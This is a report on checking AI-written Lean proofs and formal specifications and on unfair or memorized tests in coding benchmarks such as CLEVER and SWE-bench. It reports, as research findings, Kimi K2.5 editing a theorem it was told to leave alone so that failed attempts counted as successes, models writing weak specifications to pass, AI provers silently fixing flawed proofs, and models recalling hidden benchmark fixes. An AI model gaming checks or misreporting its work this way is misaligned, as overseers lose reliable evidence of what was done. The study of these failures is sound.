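4. Is the proof valid?

The first big test came within days, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four questions.

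Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a Lean project can compile even when its central theorem depends, perhaps many steps back, on "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Cryspen's admitted modules had the same gap.

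The third question is meant to catch a proof whose author has changed the theorem or assumed an extra axiom. In the Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves discussions among Lean users, one contributor recommends a short "challenge" file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, Lean's main library. A tool called Comparator then compares the proof with the challenge. According to its page on Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, the user specifies the two files, the theorem and the permitted axioms. Volunteers wrote a challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. In the Goldbach demonstration, Comparator had no independent statement to compare the proof with, because the misleading statement was itself the challenge.

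For the fourth question, the volunteers ran several independently written checkers on the exported proof to guard against bugs in Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in such bugs this year.

A computer with enough memory can answer the last three questions. The first needs a person, and how hard it is depends little on the length of the proof. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could answer the first question quickly for Alpöge's 17-million-line proof without having to read the code.

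Other subjects need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. To know what the theorem means, a reader must check the definitions in about 5,600 of those lines, which is 18 times the length of Ho and colleagues' transcription of ML-KEM. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

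He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable evidence against errors that make the statement too strong, but as with Fermat and Goldbach, a proof can't rule out errors that make it too weak. If the library's definition of one sporadic group described a different group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition were so loose that it let extra groups in, the theorem would only become easier to prove.

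### Whether Lean checks the written argument

A theorem can pass all four of Buzzard's tests while the proof in the accompanying paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen explain why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). Given a correct Lean statement and a written proof, an AI system drafts Lean code using the written proof as a guide, then revises the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, regardless of whether it follows the written proof, so the AI can repair a mistake in that proof or take a different route entirely.

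They tried this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof of this fact that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that neither factor is negative in that range. This factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that the result compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

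This undermines one of the traditional reasons to formalise. Lee suggests that a mathematician who is unsure of a proof can formalise it to see whether it fails. Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment for that purpose in 2020, and a team finished it in 2022. The method works only if whoever translates the proof reports where the argument failed. An AI told to produce code that compiles may fix the problem without reporting it.

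The main example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* is a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It shows that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis and colleagues found that two steps in the Lean code differ from the paper.

One is a bound in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an operation N that differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and the bound limits how large the result can be when one undoes N. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that a function F or any of its derivatives up to order m can reach. The two versions are:

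- OpenAI's paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- OpenAI's Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants C and K may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. The difference comes from the last step, where the paper sums 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of a two-dimensional grid, while the Lean proof sums 1/(1 + |k|)⁴.

The paper's sum converges because the number of grid points at a distance of about r from the centre grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The mismatch is therefore not evidence of a mistake in the paper. The weaker bound probably doesn't matter much to the theorem either, since F has derivatives of every order.

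The other mismatch is in a bound on pressure. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operation and gets a different bound. Perhaps the AI chose the simpler fact because it was easier to prove in Lean from scratch. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they concede that the code "tells us that the theorem is correct".

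So the theorem is proved, and the disagreement is about how much to trust the paper. Bastounis and colleagues want the paper peer reviewed like any other proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is less concerned. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) quotes him as saying that "mistakes in stating problems are serious", but reports that he worries less about differences in how a proof is argued if the result stands.

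De Moura is right if the only question is whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want more. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that people who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do many other things. For that, they need a written argument that works. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a simpler case. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge published only a four-page note and the code. There was therefore no written proof for the code to contradict or for anyone to learn from.

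For Lech's conjecture, both positions lead to the same advice. Lean has checked only a corollary, so if the written argument contains an error, the conjecture itself may still be open.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much larger claim, that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument begins with an imaginary textbook, whose author lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p. The author defines s as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, sets r = 1/(s + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

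The remark is school algebra if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, s does not exist and neither does r. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark in that case.

For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solves the equation for every n, so s does not exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets s to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra. The zero hides the fact that s does not exist, much as a zero hid the problem in the Goldbach demonstration.

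The next step is to show that no program can detect every such case:

- The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly every time.
- For any program, one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Nine unknowns are enough.
- The question whether s exists can therefore amount to asking whether some program runs for ever on at least one of its inputs.
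- That is harder than the halting problem. A machine that could somehow solve the halting problem could try the inputs one at a time, and it would find a bad one if there were any. If there were none, it would go on searching and never be able to report this. The proof shows that no cleverer method would always work either.

Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" produce harder versions of the problem, and there is no hardest version, which is what the slogan means. The technical measure of difficulty is the number of nested limits a computation needs, where one limit is a guess that the computer may revise many times but eventually gets right. A translator that always gave the right output, including the right refusals, would have to solve problems that need more than any fixed number of limits.

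The mathematics looks sound, but it has little bearing on whether experts can trust a particular formal statement they have read. The theorem rules out a single method that answers correctly for every possible text, but a correct answer for a particular text is still possible, as the example of x₁ + x₂ − n shows. Similarly, programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, despite the halting problem. The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and say that an AI translator will have to give that answer in many cases.

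If the theorem were a reason to distrust translation in general, it would count against human translators too, unless people can solve problems that no computer can. The difficulty in the example arguably comes from the textbook, whose author assumed without proof that s exists, rather than from translation. A translator could write the assumption into the formal statement as a condition, "if there is such a number, then …", and leave readers to judge it. By Bastounis and colleagues' standard, this would still be a mistranslation whenever s does not exist, but a reviewer would find it more useful than a refusal and much safer than a 0 given without warning.

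*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) accepts their theorem and divides the task in two. A program can always list candidate readings of a sentence, but no program can always choose the faithful one, so someone still has to make that choice, though for one sentence at a time.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean. Experts compared 494 items with the originals and judged 473 of them (95.7%) to be faithful. Lean also accepted the 21 unfaithful items, about one per paper. The result covers only one field.

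In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who opened the files and were unimpressed. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements had Lean versions, and he could not find one version without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the AI had proved only those parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. These complaints cover individual books rather than all 26. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems.

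### Who reads the statements

Mathlib is the most thorough attempt at human review. According to Hales, it contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Reviewers examine each addition, and people who later use a definition may notice if it is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. The later proofs would still be formally valid, but they would be about something other than what readers thought.

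This kind of review is slow, and some projects have given it up. Lean Pool, a library for work outside Mathlib's scope, relies on automatic code checks and the judgement of language models so that it can grow faster.

Another approach is to ask the author of the paper. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that displays each condition of a Lean theorem beside the assumption in the paper that it represents, and marks conditions that the paper leaves implicit. The author can check these without reading the proofs, which matters when a single paper takes about 26,000 lines of Lean. The system also reports failures. For one paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, although neither was a main result. This is what Lee hoped to get from formalisation. The weakness of asking the author is that they may read the meaning they intended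 into the code.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* proposes measuring progress against the paper item by item, so that a missing main theorem would show up as a gap. This check would have flagged the Lech paper immediately.

HumanLean, a project led by Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, tries to make the formal text easier to read. Its output includes the assumptions and outside results that a proof relies on, so that another expert can follow the proof. According to Cole, Vechev's group found that the paper and code were inconsistent in publications from OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several of the mismatches she reports, the code proves the result by a different method. Cole describes Buzzard's 38 cases as the same problem, but they are more serious than those mismatches.

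Vechev's group tested the system on nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The main statement was missing for 13% of OpenAI's Lean-backed theorems, and a system that got that share of its papers wrong would still get nine in a row right about 28% of the time. De Moura questions whether another AI tool is the right answer.

Vechev worries that there are too few experts to check this much material, especially when it is machine-written and hard to read. The amount is likely to grow. Hales mentions a project launched in September that aims to translate "all known math into formal code". In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet worked through the four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though anyone was free to do so.

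## Specifications written by AI for programs written by AI

A reader who doubts a Lean theorem can compare it with the paper it came from. Someone who asks an AI system for a program has usually written only a few sentences, so there is much less to check a formal specification against. Researchers are nevertheless building systems in which a model writes both the specification and the program, because writing specifications by hand is slow and few engineers can do it.

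### From a request to a verified program

These systems work in four steps:

1. A person describes in ordinary words what the program should do.
2. A model turns the description into a formal specification. Its precondition defines the valid inputs, and its postcondition defines the correct outputs for each of them.
3. A model writes the program, along with a proof or enough annotations for a solver to find one.
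4. A checker compares the program with the specification and returns pass or fail.

Only the first step involves what the person wants, so if the model misreads the request in step 2, the checker in step 4 can't detect the error.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the description allows. Their example is a program that receives a sorted list and a number k. It should return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. A specification can get this wrong in at least four ways:

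| Error in the specification | Case that exposes it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The list must be strictly increasing | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid list | A wrong program can pass |
| The list need not be sorted | 3, 2, 3 is not a valid list | A correct program can fail |
| −1 is never a correct answer | k = 24 is not in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A correct program can fail |
| Any position of k will do | Position 3 is not the first 20 | A wrong program can pass |

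The first error, an overly strict precondition, shrinks the set of inputs the program has to handle. It is easy to overlook because a stricter precondition looks like extra care. A textbook binary search starts in the middle of the list, finds a 20 at position 2 and returns 2, although the first 20 is at position 1. If the specification excludes lists with repeated numbers, that program is provably correct.

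### The CLEVER audit

Researchers test faithfulness in three main ways. They prove the specification equivalent to one an expert wrote, run it on examples it should accept or reject, or read it.

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, compares a model's specifications with reference specifications that the benchmark's developers wrote in Lean. For each problem, the model reads the description, writes its own specification without seeing the reference, and then has to prove the two equivalent. It also has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed every stage on more than one problem.

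Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI systems, built around Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, on the whole benchmark. A system that could not prove equivalence could report that a specification was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description, but it had to support this with an argument or a counterexample. Sosso and colleagues merged Claude's reports into one verdict per problem, inspected them by hand, and sent the findings to CLEVER's developers, who accepted all of them:

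- In 80 problems, the reference specification was wrong.
- In 13, the reference was sound but the description also allowed another reading, and Claude never matched the reference.
- In 4, some fixed part of the benchmark made the task impossible. Two of these would have required a proof of an open conjecture, such as the Collatz conjecture.

Two problems belong to two of these groups, so the findings affect 95 of the 161.

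One reference specification for a cipher describes decryption instead of encryption. Another picks out the smallest prime when the description calls for the largest. Several accept trivial programs, like the empty-list program from the sorting example. For instance, a function that should remove the vowels from a text can return nothing.

Most of the errors (48 of the 80) involve slips in Lean notation. The most common is writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, the reference specification for a calculation modulo p requires that p be positive and that the result be right. No program can meet this specification when someone enters 0 for p. The developers should have required the right result only if p is positive.

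When the reference is wrong, an equivalence test rejects a correct specification and accepts one that repeats the mistake. Across all its runs, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems but proved equivalence for only 67. The figures were 150 and 60 for GPT-5.4, and 140 and 46 for Kimi. The systems themselves judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts.

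In seven runs, a system proved equivalence on a problem with a known flaw. Three of its specifications repeated the reference's mistake, and two used the same faulty helper function. The other two proofs were vacuous. CLEVER's theorem is that any program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other. If no program can meet either, the theorem is trivially true, however different the specifications are.

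CLEVER's developers wrote reference specifications to check models' specifications against, but the references needed checking too. The audit that checked them could also be wrong, though there is good evidence that it is mostly right. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose reports did not count towards the verdicts, between them identified the reference as wrong in 77 of 81 cases (the 80 wrong references and the faulty helper). CLEVER's developers had missed these errors, but it is easier to check a specific counterexample than to find one. If anything, 80 is probably too low, since the comparison can't reveal an error that the model and the reference share.

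### Checking by example

Agarwal and colleagues evaluated AI-written specifications without expert references. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, and asked models to write specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Verus specifications are logical formulas that do not normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that turns them into executable checks. They then tried each specification on Codeforces' official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs.

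Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The other frontier models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and the open models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Newer models would probably do better. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method is an approximation, because passing is good evidence only if the tests cover the boundary cases. Success rates fell steadily as they added tests, so 77.8% is probably an overestimate. A language model asked to judge the specifications did worse than the tests, missing 26% of the failures they caught.

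*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, which tests its specification before it writes any code. In one example, the program has to decide whether a list is a rotated sorted list. The draft specification required only that the list have this property if the program answers "true", so a program that always answers "false" would pass. For the list 1, 2, 3, LeetProof searched for an answer other than "true" that the draft allowed, found "false", and rejected the draft.

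Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with the references for 188 problems from VERINA, another Lean benchmark. The experiments used GPT-5.2.

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Reference was wrong | 16 |
| Precondition differed but was acceptable | 14 |
| Description was ambiguous | 3 |
| LeetProof's specification was too strict | 2 |
| LeetProof's specification was wrong | 3 |

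Their headline accuracy of 97.4% counts the first four rows, which total 183. The paper also gives a subtotal of 169, which seems to leave out the 14 preconditions. Only 80% of the specifications were strictly equivalent to the reference. The rest of the 97.4% depends on the researchers' own judgement, although VERINA's developers have acknowledged 15 of the 16 errors in their references. The three wrong specifications impose limits that every test case satisfied, so testing could not detect the errors.

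The same kind of testing flagged 18 problems in CLEVER in less than a day on a laptop. Fourteen of them are among the audit's 80, so it missed the other 66. Two more are among the 13 problems with two defensible readings, which differ over whether the order of a list matters. LeetProof assumes that each input has one right answer, so the testing flagged references that allowed any order as too weak.

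*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each postcondition with an executable version and, in the finished dataset, a proof that the two agree on all valid inputs, so tests of the executable version also apply to the postcondition. Wang and colleagues used such tests, together with language-model judges, to train two small open models. The larger, with 27 billion parameters, wrote an acceptable specification at the first attempt for 65.7% of 300 problems, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5, 43.8% for Kimi K3, 29.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. The trained model had an advantage because its training rewarded the same criteria used to score it. But it also beat Claude Opus 5, by 84.5% to 77.8%, on VERINA, which has its own references and tests.

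A proof that two postconditions agree doesn't show that either is right. A reviewer found that both versions shared a misunderstanding in 9 of the 300 problems. Two of the researchers also read 100 of the trained models' specifications that had passed the tests and judges. Ten were wrong, all in how they defined a valid input, as in the first row of the binary-search table.

Human review caught errors that every other check had missed, but it didn't catch them all. After one researcher had reviewed all 300 problems, attempts to prove the programs correct exposed another error.

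### When a model sets its own standard

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared specifications that models write for themselves with specifications that people prepared. They used 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python and tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.6-plus, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code. They report that checkers accepted programs 12.4 percentage points less often when the model had written the specification itself (80.3% against 92.7%). In their tables, that gap is for plain self-written specifications with a step that repairs failing programs. The gap is 17.0 points for CodeNova, their full method, which also prompts the model to write a more detailed specification.

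A model that writes its own specification can make its task easier, but it can also accidentally make it harder. The curated specification for a C function that doubles every number in an array includes an explicit condition that the results must not overflow, which helps the checker complete the proof. The model's version lacked this condition, and the checker ran out of time. For two Rust functions that multiply numbers, the curated specification was harder because it required a proof that the multiplication was safe. Qian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the gap as a direct measure of errors in specifications.

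A better measure is how many requirements a specification covers. Qian and colleagues listed the requirements for each problem and checked automatically whether the model's specification implied all of them. Without repairs or extra prompting, checkers accepted 71% of the programs, but only about 44% of the programs both passed and had a complete specification. So nearly four in ten of the accepted programs had an incomplete one. Pass rates can hide this problem. Of Kimi's 100 Rust programs, 91 passed with either kind of specification, but only 57 of those with self-written specifications covered every requirement. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the scoring gives no credit for clauses it can't interpret, and people wrote the lists, which could contain mistakes like CLEVER's.

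When Qian and colleagues prompted Kimi to write fuller specifications, the number of Rust programs that passed fell from 91 to 60. A developer who rewarded a model only for verified programs would therefore encourage it to write weak specifications. Qian and colleagues freeze each specification before the model writes any code, so the model can't weaken it later. The CLEVER audit needed a similar safeguard. In early runs, Kimi K2.5 often changed text it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. As a result, some failed attempts appeared as successes until Sosso and colleagues made their software restore the original text.

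In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) argues for a stricter separation, in which evaluation rests on deterministic execution instead of a model's opinion. He reasons that a model judging its own output will probably approve its own mistakes, which he calls the "Oracle Tautology". In his experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 20 programs from two fixed specifications, and all 20 passed about 1,000 test cases each. But for the ten pricing programs, his protocol also used prompts to generate the tests. Those tests give the same result every time, but the result still depends on a model if a model wrote the expected answers.

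The audit supports keeping the oracle separate, because the errors in CLEVER's references came to light when two specifications with different authors disagreed. It does not support the idea that a separate oracle is reliable, since people wrote those references independently of the models and half were wrong. Claude's own specifications were nearly all valid, though Claude was also the main judge of their validity.

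### Proofs instead of tests

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that benchmarks should require a proof that each program meets a formal specification. Tests, unlike proofs, cover only a sample of inputs. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. An overflow bug in Java's standard binary search went undetected for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough list.

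Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for two Lean benchmarks and then try to prove each program right or wrong. On VERINA, the models proved 15% and 19% of their programs correct. Another 60% and 53% passed the tests, but the models could not prove them right or wrong. Neither model proved any program wrong that had passed the tests. The experiment therefore shows how little the models could prove, and the researchers state that it does not estimate how often wrong programs pass tests. The shortage of proofs looks temporary, because in the audit the same Claude model, with better tools, proved its programs correct for 70 of the 78 CLEVER problems that were feasible and had a sound reference.

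The audit raises a more serious objection, which is that many proofs used the wrong standard:

| System | Programs proved correct against the reference | Reference or helper was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 24 |

These programs may still do what the description asks, but about a third of the proofs don't establish that they do. Among the flawed problems, Claude was most likely to complete a proof when the reference was too weak. It did so for 13 of those 17 problems, compared with 21 of the other 64.

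Amrollahi and colleagues limit the guarantee to the stated specification, so a benchmark that replaced its tests with proofs would lose one of its checks on that specification. The program that always answers "false" provably meets LeetProof's first draft of the specification, but a single test would show that it is wrong. It makes more sense to use proofs to check the code and examples to check the specification.

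### Who signs off

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) of IBM Research tried making a person responsible for the specification while leaving the code unread. His case study is money transfers in an online bank, which he described in words and simple mathematics. ChatGPT pointed out ambiguities, proved that a transfer never changes the total amount of money in the bank, and wrote the program. It later translated the description into contracts in Z, a formal notation.

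The contract for a transfer named a paying user and a paying account but did not require the user to own the account, so it allowed transfers out of someone else's account. The proof could not reveal this, because a theft, like a legitimate transfer, leaves the total unchanged. Farchi's description had required ownership, and he noticed the omission when he reviewed the contract.

The corrected contract appears to have another gap, because it doesn't require the two accounts to be different. If someone transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account, the contract requires the new balance to be both 70 and 130, so it doesn't define what the program should do. The proof treats the accounts as separate and doesn't cover this case. The program probably handles such transfers sensibly, since Farchi's simulation chose accounts at random and its check on the total never failed.

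Farchi acknowledges the study's weaknesses. His proofs concern the specification, and nothing proves that the code meets it. The same person wrote the specification and judged the results, mainly by looking at the program's output. Farchi doesn't know which version of ChatGPT he used, and the model sometimes dropped sections without warning when a specification was longer than a few pages.

He also had an easier job than a bank would. He knew what he wanted, could read Z and had a short contract to review. In a bank, the people who know what customers and regulators expect probably can't read Z or Lean, and the engineers who can may not know the requirements. Feng and colleagues suggest showing users the inputs and outputs that a specification accepts, so they can judge it without reading the formal text. Any bank clerk could have spotted the theft in a list of permitted transfers, if the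 list included a transfer from someone else's account.

If nobody reads the code, whoever approved the specification also has to keep checking that it still describes what people need. Di Santi uses "specification debt" for the problems that build up when requirements contradict a contract or rest on outdated assumptions.

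## Hidden tests in coding benchmarks

CLEVER's developers wrote their reference specifications to judge models. The best-known coding benchmarks instead reuse tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a language model real bugs to fix and grades it with the tests that came with the original fixes. AI companies quoted its scores when they launched models, and OpenAI also used them to assess how dangerous its models might be. In 2026 OpenAI reported that many tests were unfair, first in the version of SWE-bench it had helped create and then in the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

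### How a past fix becomes an oracle

SWE-bench draws on 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem begins with an issue, which is a bug report or a request that the project has since dealt with. The programmer who dealt with it submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code, along with new tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark uses this material:

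1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The model edits the code.
3. The checker runs the tests from the pull request, which fail on the old code and pass on the original fix.
4. The checker also runs older tests that passed both before and after the fix, in case the model has broken something else.

The model gets credit only if every test passes. These tests are a derived oracle, in the terms of Barr and colleagues' survey, and using them takes little extra work because the projects' programmers have already written them. The new tests fail when the bug is present, which is solid evidence that they can detect it. But the programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change and had no reason to allow for other ways of making it.

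A problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how a hidden test can reject a reasonable solution. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether he was missing something. A model might reasonably make the setting work, but the maintainers decided to retire it. Their test requires a warning, in exact words, that the setting is unused and will disappear in version 0.24. They chose the wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

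### Three reviewers per problem

In 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's developers tried to remove flawed problems from the benchmark. They had 93 Python programmers screen 1,699 problems, with three people rating each one separately. The reviewers scored how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution, each from 0 to 3, with 3 the worst. OpenAI discarded any problem that even one reviewer gave a 2 or a 3 on either measure.

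The screening removed 68.3% of the problems. Reviewers had flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and many had both faults. Of the roughly 540 that remained, 500 became SWE-bench Verified. The best score for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase came from a shift towards easier problems, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible problems.

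The screening was much stricter about false rejects than about false accepts. Reviewers had no scale for rating whether the tests would pass a bad solution, though they could mention it in a box for other comments. They also didn't necessarily know the projects beforehand, although they had time to study the code. To notice an unfair test, a reviewer has to think of a correct solution that it would reject, which is difficult in unfamiliar code.

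### The audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they found. The percentages imply these numbers:

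| Finding | Share of audited problems | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the original fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

The engineers judged 82 of the 138 problems, or 59.4%, to be flawed. The rate for the whole benchmark may differ because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found hard, and unfair tests make a problem hard. If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, or about one in six. The other 362 probably include flawed problems too. Because o3 solved them consistently, their tests can't reject every solution, but some may accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures would not reveal.

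All 82 had got past three reviewers in 2024, any one of whom could have removed them.

One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of other programs. A user filed an issue because these diagrams left out type hints, the notes programmers add to say that a value is, for example, text. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the file of new tests begins by importing it. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model could make pyreverse draw the right diagram and still fail with an import error before any test ran.

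One SWE-bench problem, taken from the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, has tests that cover more than its description. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The pull request that corrected this also fixed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. SWE-bench's description mentions only the missing zero, while its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often added the zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

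Neither set of tests was wrong in its own project. The pylint tests checked a function that existed, and the SymPy tests checked everything the programmer had changed. They became unfair when the benchmark paired them with task descriptions that didn't contain the same information.

### Remembering the answer

The projects, their fixes and their tests are all public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

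OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the lines where it belonged. GPT-5 had access to the real fixes and could have revealed them in its questions, but another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The exercise shows that the models had memorized some problems, but not how many they would have failed otherwise.

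Still, 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a benchmark of 500, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. That gain compares different models, so it need not have come from those problems, but the differences companies were advertising had become small enough that memorization could explain them.

Memorisation distorts results most when the tests are unfair. On a fair test, a model that remembers the fix has an advantage, but a model that works out its own fix will also pass. On the pylint tests, a model that works out its own fix fails unless it happens to choose the name `get_annotation`. On problems like that, the benchmark mostly measures whether a model has seen the answer.

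OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Until something better existed, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which sells evaluation services to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro to address both of these problems. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how others can reuse the code, and Scale expected this to discourage companies from training on them. People rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements and, for some tasks, a description of the solution's required interface. These details could have prevented the pylint failure. People also checked that the tests were relevant and gave the same result each time.

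Some faulty tests ended up in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. In February, Scale announced in the benchmark's code repository that it had removed several outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025. Such a test can be correct when written but reject correct work once the year changes.

OpenAI's evidence for recommending Pro that month was about memorisation. It had questioned models about Pro as well and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It did not report a comparable check of Pro's tests.

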